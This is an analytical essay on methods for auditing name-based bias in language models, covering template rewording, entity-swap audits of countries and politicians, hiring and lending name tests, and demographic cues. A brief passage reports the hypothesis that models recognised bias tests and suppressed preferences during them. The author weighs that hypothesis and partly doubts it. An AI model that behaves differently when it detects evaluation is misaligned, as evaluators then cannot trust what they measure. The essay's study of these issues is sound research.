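Testing ten times as many names with the same five templates barely changes the true error but makes the result look three times as precise. Using fewer names and more templates gives a much better estimate from the same number of scores.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the same argument about language-model evaluations in general. A margin of error that ignores differences in wording becomes more misleading as the number of test items grows. Messing therefore treats prompt wordings as a random factor, meaning a sample from all the wordings one might have used, provided they all measure the same thing.

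Wording does not always matter much. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while the choice of the model that judged the answers accounted for 44%. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of cultural values, differences between prompts accounted for 27% of the variation, but the main result remained significant after adjusting for them. These figures do not concern gaps between names, so a name audit needs its own small trial with several wordings.

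The statistical model also needs a term for the interaction between name and template, because that interaction makes the gap between names change with the wording. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) treats brand names and prompts as separate random factors and warns that any interaction between them ends up in the residual, the variation that the model leaves unexplained.

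Treating the templates as a random factor makes the margin of error more realistic but adds no information. In the fill-in task, the four rewordings gave an average of 52.5% for positive traits, with a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points. If they were a random sample of wordings, the 95% confidence interval would cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. The calculation also can't correct for a poor selection of templates. If all the templates describe adults, the interval applies only to sentences that describe adults.

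Using more templates reduces the error, as long as they are really different. Forty rewordings of seven sentences contain less information than forty independent sentences. Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023) built *CALM* from 224 templates taken from sixteen existing datasets and filled with 50 names from each of seven groups. When they reworded the templates much as Selvam and colleagues had done, the bias scores of five models rose by a relative 2% to 10%, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

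Even a bias score that stays stable when templates are reworded can partly reflect chance. For each template, CALM divides the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups by the average accuracy, then averages the results across templates. If a model had a 60% chance of being right for every name, with 50 names per group, the best and worst of four groups would still differ by about 14 percentage points by chance, giving a bias score of about 24%. Llama-2-7B scored 26.7%. Real models often give the same answer for nearly every name in a template, so the chance component is probably smaller, but CALM doesn't subtract it from the score.

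Gupta and colleagues found large differences between groups in single templates, but when they averaged accuracy over all templates, the groups differed by at most 3%. They attribute the small difference to the diversity of the templates. Random errors, or real differences in opposite directions, may also have cancelled out.

Language models can now write new templates with little effort, and *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used one to avoid repetitive sentences. But automatic rewording can change the content as well as the style. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told two models to rewrite consumer complaints in the styles of different kinds of people while preserving every fact. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One found changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of the sample, and the other found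 them in 11.7%.

Priest's results also show why an average gap is not enough. Differences between the groups' styles changed the rate of monetary compensation by less than half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions on compensation 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. In a name-based test, a researcher can report the gap in each template and the number of templates in which it reversed. Some of the variation between templates comes from using few names, so the researcher should also report the margin of error for each template. Sampling natural sentences, as Guo and Caliskan did, also shows how much the results vary, but it brings back the differences in context.

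If a company screens every applicant with the same prompt, the relevant result is the gap measured with that prompt, even if its wording is unusual. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt.

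## Entity names swapped through thousands of generated sentences

Critics of template tests complain that the sentences are too few and too artificial, but many real sentences suit only one name. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into sentences from European news outlets. They had to leave out every sentence that a swap would make false or ungrammatical, such as one that calls Donald Trump the US president. They kept 450 sentences and prepared a male and a female version of each.

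In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had a language model write the sentences instead. They produced about 1,000 templates for each of twelve tasks and filled them with the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies, and 228 countries and territories. With so many templates, no single wording can determine the result, but the remaining differences between names are harder to interpret.

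### Sentences written to fit a label

For countries, the four tasks are to judge whether an action is credible, how urgent a humanitarian situation is, how serious a breach of international law is, and what sentiment a sentence expresses. To make a template, the researchers drew five keywords at random, such as "taskforce" and "chance", and chose the label the sentence should get. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then wrote a sentence about "X" that implied the label without stating it. The researchers instructed it to use a journalistic style and avoid real places and events. In one template meant to be "not credible", X hastily set up a taskforce with little chance of changing anything.

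The text should determine the label, whichever name replaces the placeholder X. If a model's answer changes when "Syria" replaces "Sweden", the researchers count the change as bias.

Sixteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, labelled the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese. The four prompt formats came with or without worked examples and gave the labels as words or numbers. There were 16 × 3 × 4 = 192 settings in total, and 1.9 billion combinations of name, template and setting.

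The models' labels often differed from the intended ones. On the F1 scale, where 1 means perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.87 for credibility, but only 0.45 for humanitarian urgency and 0.38 for the seriousness of companies' regulatory violations. The last task has six labels, which makes errors more likely, but the sentences may also be ambiguous. Elbouanani and colleagues describe filtering the sentences for length and complexity, but they don't report testing whether human readers would choose the intended labels. In one urgency template, conditions deteriorate rapidly after weeks of blocked aid and mass displacement, which a reader could reasonably label either "high" or "critical".

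### From label probabilities to a score

Each label has a weight, and better outcomes have higher weights. For credibility, "credible" counts 2 and "not credible" counts 1. The raw score of a name in a template is the expected weight:

s(name, template) = Σ P(label | template, name) · weight(label), summed over the labels.

If a model gives "credible" a probability of 75%, the raw score is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. The researchers then standardise this score across all names in the same template:

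δ(name, template) = (s(name, template) − average s of all names) / standard deviation of s across all names.

Finally, they average δ over each task's templates and then over the four tasks. A country with a final score of 0.5 is on average half a standard deviation above the mean of all countries in the same template.

Standardising puts two-label and six-label tasks on the same scale, but it also gives every template the same weight, however little the names affect its scores. The example below uses invented scores for three countries in two credibility templates.

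| Country | Raw score, template 1 | Raw score, template 2 | Average raw score | Standardised, template 1 | Standardised, template 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.75 | 1.0010 | 1.376 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| B | 1.60 | 1.0015 | 1.301 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.45 | 1.0020 | 1.226 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |

In the first template, the probability of "credible" falls from 75% for A to 45% for C, which is enough to change the label. In the second, the model assigns a probability of at least 99.8% to the action being not credible, and changing the name changes that probability by only 0.001. Yet the two templates cancel out exactly, so differences too small to affect any decision erase A's clear advantage in the first template.

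Standardising also changes what a wide spread of scores means. If a task has m templates, and r is the average correlation between the names' scores in any two of them, the formulas imply that

variance of the task scores across names = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) · r.

With 1,000 templates, this is almost equal to r. The spread therefore depends on how consistently the templates rank the names. As with WEAT's effect size, the absolute size of the differences does not affect it.

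### Rich and poor countries

Western industrialised countries averaged 0.277, and countries of the Global South averaged −0.053. Sweden (0.62) and Denmark (0.60) scored highest, while North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) scored lowest. In all four tasks, the richest countries scored above average and the poorest scored below it.

The gap between the West and the Global South has a very large effect size (d = 1.94), but the researchers calculated d after averaging each country's scores over thousands of sentences, which removes most of the variation between sentences. In a single template, the gap is 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Western country would outscore a random Global South country in about 59% of comparisons within a template. For Sweden and North Korea, the figure would be about 91%.

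The same applies to politicians. Those from the centre to the left averaged 0.040 and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052, a gap of d = 0.96. In a single sentence, a random politician from the first group would outscore one from the second about 53% of the time. Someone who uses a model to label millions of articles has reason to worry about such a gap but can infer little from it about any one article.

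The average over four tasks can also hide opposite results. Israel averaged 0.149 in three of the tasks and −0.427 in the one on international law, so its overall score is about 0.005, almost exactly neutral. In the law task, the models also tended to rate breaches as more serious when the country was the United States, China, Russia or the United Kingdom, a pattern that wealth doesn't explain. Where wealth does fit the scores, the confound from the embedding tests applies here too, because people also write more about rich countries.

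### Model size and instruction tuning

Elbouanani and colleagues compared models by their average absolute score, which was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones (d = 0.29, a small effect). Given the variance formula, the difference may reflect only that larger models rank the names more consistently. In their earlier experiment with politicians, they avoided this problem by averaging the predicted sentiment without dividing by the standard deviation, and the large Qwen and Llama models still showed wider political gaps than the small ones.

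Larger models may simply rely more on what they already know about a name. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, put statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measured how far the answer moved. They call the average movement a name's susceptibility:

susceptibility = average over statements of Σ P(answer with statement) · log [P(answer with statement) / P(answer without it)],

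where the sum runs over the possible answers. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question. The difference generally grew with model size. Many of the statements were false, so ignoring them was often sensible. In the audit, the same habit would count as bias.

The evidence on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, is weaker. The average absolute score was 0.432 for models without it and 0.346 for models with it, but the effect size d was only 0.086, and the researchers class anything below 0.2 as negligible. The abstract of the version published in July 2026, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models*, still lists the reduction as a finding. The paper gives the same two numbers, with d = 0.434, for how much scores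 vary between languages. At least one of the two results probably contains a copying error. The researchers also say they compared tuned and untuned models as independent groups, although they could have paired each of the four untuned models with its tuned counterpart.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) attributes geopolitical bias to training after the initial learning from text, which seems to contradict the audit. It uses 79 fixed scenarios about two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, with the roles reversed in half the variants. The model must say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. If it names the same country both times, the researchers discard the scenario.

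Both results could be right. The audit covers only sentence labelling. Instruction tuning may make a model stick more closely to the text in that task, while also teaching it to favour certain countries when a user asks it to take sides.

### Comparison with real sentences

To check whether generated sentences give realistic results, Elbouanani and colleagues scored the same names in real sentences from four datasets and in sentences generated to match each dataset. They correlated the two sets of scores. The main results cover the tuned and untuned versions of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and an appendix adds five other models. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across models and languages.

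| Dataset and names | Task | Llama-3-70B, both versions | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-TSC, politicians | Sentiment | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| MAD-TSC, parties | Sentiment | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
| P-Stance, politicians | For or against | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| FinEntity, companies | Sentiment | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.73 to 0.95 |
| LIAR, news sources | Truthfulness | 0.74 to 0.97 | 0.57 to 0.97 |

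Most of these correlations are high, but none of the datasets contains countries. Of the twelve tasks in the audit, the comparison covers only sentiment towards politicians and companies. Nobody has checked the templates on humanitarian urgency or international law against real text, although they produced some of the most striking results.

The real sentences were also less natural than the term suggests. The researchers replaced the original name with a placeholder and had GPT-5.1 rewrite sentences that mentioned confounding details such as gender, places or specific policies. The same model wrote the artificial sentences, so the two sets may share some of its patterns. One artificial sentence contains part of the name of the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which suggests that the generator took keywords from the real dataset. The rewriting was necessary for a fair swap, but it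 means the correlations compare generated templates with edited real ones, not with the sentences in which each name normally appears.

Averages over many sentences can also agree closely when single sentences do not. If r is again the average correlation between two templates, the correlation between the averages of two sets of m templates is

m · r / (1 + (m − 1) · r).

With r = 0.02 and 1,000 templates in each set, this is 0.95. The rankings of the names would then be almost unrelated between two single sentences but almost identical between the two averages. Such a low r is realistic because, by the variance formula, it would give an average absolute score of about 0.11. That is close to the 0.105 for larger models, though the 0.105 pools several tasks and settings.

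*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found a similar pattern when it reworded questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3%, but many individual answers changed. A high correlation in the validation therefore supports claims about how a model treats a name on average, but not about how it treats the name in a single sentence.

The measure from the 2025 experiment would show this better. For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues calculated the entropy of the labels across names:

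entropy = −Σ p(label) · log p(label),

where p is the share of names that get the label. It is zero if every name gets the same label. In the example with three countries, the first template has an entropy of 0.64 (with natural logarithms), because C gets a different label from A and B. The second has an entropy of zero, so its tiny differences no longer count. Entropy doesn't show which names benefit, so researchers would have to report it alongside the averages.

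Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in wording can still shift their scores, as happened in the rewording experiments. Prompt format made little difference (d of 0.14 to 0.18), but the formats varied the examples and labels around the sentence, not the sentence itself.

### Knowledge or unfairness

The researchers also concede that their scores may reflect knowledge of the world as well as unfairness. A model that predicts more urgent needs in a country at war may be right. They respond that the templates leave no room for such knowledge. If conditions deteriorated after weeks of blocked aid, they argue, the urgency is high whether X is Sweden or Sudan, and a model that gives Sweden a lower rating has not taken the stated conditions into account.

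This example is less clear than they suggest. The sentence describes how conditions changed, but not how bad they were before. An aid worker might reasonably assume that Sweden started with fuller warehouses and more hospital beds. The low F1 of 0.45 on this task also suggests that the text often doesn't determine the label. The defence is more convincing for credibility, where the models usually chose the intended label.

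Some prompts also invite outside knowledge. One tells the model it is an international policy analyst and asks it to assess the credibility of a country's action. A human analyst would consider the country's record. The sentiment prompt asks only what the sentence expresses, and most countries scored close to neutral on that task. Models may therefore use outside knowledge about a country mainly when the task seems to call for it.

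Names with unusually high or low scores also tended to have lower F1; North Korea's was 0.10 below average. The intended labels ignore the name by design, so any influence of the name counts as an error, even if it would improve a judgment about a real event. The lower F1 is therefore not clear evidence that bias makes models less accurate.

Research on companies shows that names can help. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a firm laying off 10,000 people, which is probably bad news about a struggling retailer but may be good news about a profitable technology company. They had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade in the next twelve months. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Its estimates were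 better when it read the original text than when names, numbers and similar details were masked.

About 59% of the loss in accuracy came from cases where the model cited the same passage but judged its risk differently, which would count as bias in a name-swap audit. Masking removed more than the names, but keeping only the names of companies and people restored much more of the lost accuracy than keeping only places.

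Names can also mislead a model. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, then simulated trades based on its answers. For headlines from the period its training data covered, the trades earned more when the researchers removed the company's name, especially for large companies. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company had distracted it from the headline. For later headlines, the difference was not significant overall.

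Both studies could distinguish helpful knowledge from harmful associations because they compared the model's answers with what happened later. Generated templates have to fit every name, so they describe invented events, which have no outcomes to compare the answers with.

Even an accurate association can be unfair, for example if a sound company gets a worse risk rating because many others in its country have failed. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, therefore distinguish questions about facts from questions about values. They found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models reward a model for treating all groups alike. In their own tests, groups should be treated differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. For instance, a shop that bans headwear at work may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball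 cap.

A name audit could use the same design, with a country's record relevant in some templates and irrelevant in others. A model that gave identical answers in both would fail half the test. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may fail such questions because they fall back on a simple rule of equal treatment, even when they know the relevant difference.

For comparison, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician in the 2025 experiment with a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political differences disappeared, although female names still scored slightly higher, and Russian and other non-Western names lower. Most of the original gaps must therefore have come from what the models had learned about the real politicians, but what they had learned could be accurate knowledge, prejudice or both.

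The models may have little information about obscure politicians beyond their names. In the 2026 audit, most of the pairs of politicians with the most similar results shared a first name, as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar did.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) applied the idea to countries, using 5,600 pairs of prompts about international conflicts. All seven models treated countries in tension or active conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of the difference came from models refusing to answer or rejecting the premise for one country but not the other. The audit's fixed list of labels has no category for either response.

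*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compares models' rankings of uncooperative countries with a reference ranking for each of eight functions of the UN Security Council. Every model ranked China as less cooperative than the reference did for six of the eight functions. For Russia, the models matched the reference for five functions and ranked it as less cooperative for the other three. This comparison can separate a deserved bad reputation from an undeserved one, which the audit's score of −0.54 for Russia can't do. But the comparison is only as reliable as the reference ranking, and governments would disagree about how cooperative Russia is.

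## Applications and advice requests that differ only in a name

An invented job applicant, unlike a country, has no record outside the file that could justify treating two applicants with the same file differently. Two 2026 studies looked for such differences in how language models responded to files on job applicants, borrowers and patients, and to requests for advice.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

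Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models assess requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked several requests side by side. If this pattern is general, it could explain why earlier tests of the same models reached opposite conclusions.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they took twelve files without names, such as résumés or credit records, and put each file under 40 full names, five for each combination of gender and racial or ethnic group (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received 40,726 requests in total.

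In the rating format, a model scored one file from 1 to 5. In the decision format, it answered yes or no on whether to shortlist an applicant, approve credit or send a patient to urgent care. In the ranking format, it ranked four files and could give ties.

Some rankings were transparent, with the same file appearing four times, each time under a name from a different group. Others were disguised, with the names rotated among four files of different quality.

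| Ranking | Strongest file | Second | Third | Weakest file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Any one of these rankings confounds name with quality. Across all four, each group is assigned each file once, so every group's average rank is 2.5 if the names make no difference. The largest ranking penalty Lukk reported was 0.067 positions, for Asian names, or about one place lost in every fifteen rankings.

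### Thirty-six comparisons

In each field and format, Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and female names with male ones. None of these 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Their main test, which they had fixed in advance, was whether Black names in hiring did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

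One of the 36 tests came close to statistical significance after correction. In lending, Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher than White names, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.0025. The correction used requires a single small p-value among 36 to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The advantage for Black names was 0.047 points in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and only 0.003 in triage.

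I read the results as weak evidence of a small advantage for Black names in two of the three fields, because Lukk had already found that Black names gained 0.090 points in ratings, so this direction was predicted, and a correction for 36 tests is rather strict. The advantage amounts to one extra rating point for about every 22 files. Vohra and Ravikiran also don't conclude that it is zero.

In the yes-or-no decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of the job applications, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names (−0.5 to 0.2). In the 2004 résumé experiment, the gap in callbacks was about three points. But a name can change a decision only if the application is close to the model's threshold, and perhaps few or none of the twelve résumés were.

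### How small a penalty the study could exclude

An imprecise test can miss a real gap, so Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis detected them.

| Planted gap (standard deviations) | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

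The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, but the analysis could not distinguish the two smallest gaps from zero. Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions, about 0.06 standard deviations, is in the range of those two gaps. The study counts no model requests for this check, so the researchers apparently added the gaps to rankings the models had already produced. If so, the check shows that the statistics can detect a large gap, but not that the models detected the names.

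The stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests. An ordinary test asks whether a gap differs from zero, and an imprecise study usually can't show that it does. An equivalence test asks whether the gap is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand, so an imprecise study fails it. The gap passes if its whole 90% interval,

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error,

lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took Lukk's published effects as margins: 0.067 positions for rankings and 0.090 points for ratings.

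| Disguised rankings | Rankings per model | Standard error | 1.645 × standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 750 | 0.027 | 0.044 |
| Lending | 150 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Triage | 150 | 0.083 | 0.137 |

In lending and triage, even an estimate of zero would have failed, because the interval would extend beyond the 0.067 margin on both sides. In hiring, the estimate was 0.008 positions in favour of Black names, and the interval, from −0.036 to 0.052, falls within the margin. The null result is firmer in hiring because Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 rankings per model after seeing that the first 150 were too few. They disclose this addition and had set the margin before making it.

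However, the test's margin comes from a penalty for Asian names, while its tight estimate is for Black names, for which Lukk found no ranking penalty. The paper reports no equally tight estimate for Asian names in hiring, so it has not ruled out the penalty on which its margin is based.

In all three fields, the rating tests rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's. The margin is narrow in hiring, where the interval ends at 0.084. Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's aid requests to their own five models. Asian names lost 0.064 positions and Black names gained 0.193 points, the same directions as before, but both intervals included zero. Aid requests may bring out effects that résumés do not, or the effects may be too small to detect.

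The quality of the files also limits what the ranking result can show, because a name has little chance to matter if the better file nearly always wins. The rankings did leave some room for other influences, since the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). That is about twice the largest difference between groups, but the study could not show that the effect of list order was reliably larger. The abstract's claim that verdicts reflect the construction of an audit "more than demographic bias" is therefore too strong.

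### Tests that models recognise

In the transparent rankings, the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. They may have detected a bias test and suppressed a preference. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank sets of four applicants from the same group whose files were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied these applicants every time too.

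They then showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request had been for, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one. The last two columns show how often the models called the request a test of fairness or bias.

| Ranking | Tied | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, names from four groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same file, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
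| Different files, names from four groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different files, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question is clearly leading. When asked it, the models reported a fairness test in 74% of the disguised rankings that contained no contrast between groups. Answers to the open question are more credible here, and they suggest the disguise worked. Neither question shows what a model noticed while it was ranking, since both came afterwards.

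I don't think the hobby rankings rule out hidden preferences as the explanation for the ties, although Vohra and Ravikiran argue that they do. The models treated the hobby rankings as fairness tests too, so they could have been equally careful in both. The simpler explanation is that identical files deserve equal ranks and the instructions allowed them. Either way, a tie doesn't show which applicant the model would rank higher if ties weren't allowed.

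Lukk's finding about money is ambiguous in the same way. When models divided $10,000 among claimants, the gaps by race averaged $36 in transparent requests and $121 in disguised ones. The gaps may have been smaller in transparent requests because the models recognized the test, or because it is easy to split a sum equally among identical claims.

### An apparent gap of 0.32 points

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran part of the hiring test with two rewordings of the instructions. With one rewording, an error in how they had distributed the names made Black names seem to score 0.32 points lower than White names (−0.42 to −0.22), which would have been by far the largest gap in the study.

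The main test paired every file with every name, which takes 12 × 40 = 480 ratings per model. The test of each rewording used only 120. If a program goes through the lists of files and names in step, restarting each list when it ends, both lists end together after 120 steps. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, each file has then been paired with only every fourth name. If the names are listed in a regular order by group, some groups get better files than others.

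Under the original instructions, the files that now carried Black names had averaged 2.96, and those that now carried White names had averaged 3.39. To correct the error, Vohra and Ravikiran later reassigned the names so that each file had the same number from every group.

| Instructions | Black names | White names | Gap | Gap due to the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
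| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, names dealt again | 3.23 | 3.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, names dealt again | 3.27 | 3.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

When they compared the groups on the same files, the effect of the first rewording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. This is the same confound as in the toy example, with strong and weak résumés in place of sports and war sentences. Using artificial files did not prevent it, because the control works only if every group gets the same files.

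The second rewording had just as large a raw gap, but its regression gave +0.01, presumably because it attributed the difference to the files rather than the names. The same faulty schedule therefore produced an alarming result in one analysis and a reassuring one in the other. Counting how often each group appears with each file would have exposed the problem before anyone ran a regression.

### Names, dialect, past conversations and explicit statements

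A null result for names could mean that a model treats groups alike, or that it barely detects the group a name suggests. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure which was the case, but Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did for Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*.

They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether something is legal. The right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race in four ways:

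- a note before the question with the user's first name, such as Tyrone, from one of three published lists
- the question itself in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a Black or White user
- a note that states the user's race or gender.

For each question they calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it.

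They then correlated the shifts from different cues across all the questions. A high correlation means that two cues move the answers to the same questions in the same way.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.7 |
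| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black names and White names | 0.99 |

The three lists have few names in common, yet their results have a correlation of 0.99. This is not strong evidence that names measure something stable about how a model treats Black users, because the last row shows that Black and White names also moved the answers in the same way. The correlation is therefore mostly not about race, and could be an effect of having any note with a name before the question.

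Some of the agreement may also be a product of the calculation. The answer without a cue is an average of three runs for Llama and OLMo and a single run for GPT-5.2, so it contains a good deal of chance variation. The answer with Black names is an average over 100 names. When one subtracts the same noisy baseline from two such averages, both shifts contain the same noise. If names had no effect whatever and answers varied only by chance, the expected correlation between two lists would be

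1 / (1 + 1/100) = 0.99.

Each question had only one dialect version, so the same reasoning gives an expected correlation of 1/√(1.01 × 2) = 0.70 between dialect and names. The averaging would therefore make dialect look less consistent than names even if neither had any effect. The averaging doesn't fully explain the observed correlation of 0.49, so dialect probably changes the answers in its own way. Tonneau and colleagues do not discuss this problem, which they could avoid by measuring each cue's shifts against a separate set of runs without a cue.

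Their direct comparisons of Black and White users do not depend on these correlations. Results for the two groups were usually nearly equal when the cue was a name or past conversations, but often not when it was dialect or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced clear differences in opposite directions. Most differences were a few per cent, and the largest was about 8%.

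Tonneau and colleagues add that a test with a single cue would get the direction wrong in about a third of cases for race. That figure seems to include cues that showed no clear difference, because in two of the nine combinations, five of eight cues disagreed with the majority, which would be impossible if there were only two directions.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues in seven models and found that conclusions about group differences changed with the cue, although the answers correlated highly overall. More explicit cues tended to produce larger differences. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on cases of patients in pain, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant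 after correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction, and all six came from explicit statements and favoured Black patients.

### How seldom models infer race from a name

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

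| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, Rosenman list | 11.2% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Names, Elder and Hayes list | 4.7% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Names, Tzioumis list | 4.7% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Past conversations | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black about four times as often with the Rosenman list as with the Elder and Hayes list. Given this difference, the near-perfect agreement between the lists probably doesn't reflect how the model treats Black users.

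Suppose a model gives different advice only when it takes the user to be Black. The average gap between Black and White names is then

measured gap = (q_B − q_W) × G,

where q_B and q_W are the shares of Black and White names that lead to this inference, and G is the difference in advice when it does. For Llama and the Elder and Hayes list, q_B is about 5%, and the reported error rates put q_W near 2%. A difference of $3,000 in recommended salary would then appear as an average gap of roughly $90. A name test could easily miss it, even though it would matter to the people affected.

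Vohra and Ravikiran also took their names from the Elder and Hayes database. They added surnames and used other models, so the models may have inferred race from the names more often, but nobody has measured this. Their result supports the claim that these names had little effect on how the models treated these files, but it is weaker evidence of how the same models would treat an applicant whose race is obvious from the file.

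Asking a model directly about a user's race also doesn't reliably show what influences its advice. OLMo never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers, perhaps because the wording itself had an effect. GPT-5.2's inferences about race did seem to affect its salary advice. It recommended salaries $1,239 higher for users it classified as Black than for those it classified as White, after adjustment for the race the cue was meant to signal and the prompt's readability.

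### What else a name signals

Gautam (2026), in *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, distinguishes studying names from studying people through their names. If a model rates the same application lower under "Jamal" than under "Greg", it has treated two names differently. To conclude that it treats Black applicants worse, we have to assume that the names stand for racial groups and differ in no other relevant way.

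Distinctive names represent only part of a group, as Tzioumis's mortgage data showed for Black Americans, so a test that uses only the most recognisable names leaves many people out. Gender is similarly hard to represent through names. Weeber and colleagues chose names shared by men and women to include non-binary users, but relabelled this group "unisex" because having such a name does not make someone non-binary.

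Names also suggest social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgments of 1,000 full names from 11,530 Americans. On average, respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White names. When respondents in one experiment also learned what degree the person had, they still placed people with Black names in a lower class, but the gap was much smaller if the degree came from an Ivy League university.

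A detailed résumé or credit file should weaken the class signal from a name, though it may not remove it. A one-line question about weight loss contains no evidence of class besides the name. If a model answered such a question differently for Tanisha and Molly, the cause could be race, class or both.

Choosing names that signal race more clearly can increase the confounding of race with education. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among children of highly educated Black mothers, as Jalen and Nia are, than if it was more common among children of less educated Black mothers, as DaShawn and Tanisha are. A researcher who keeps only the names that everyone recognises as Black will therefore tend to keep those that also suggest less education.

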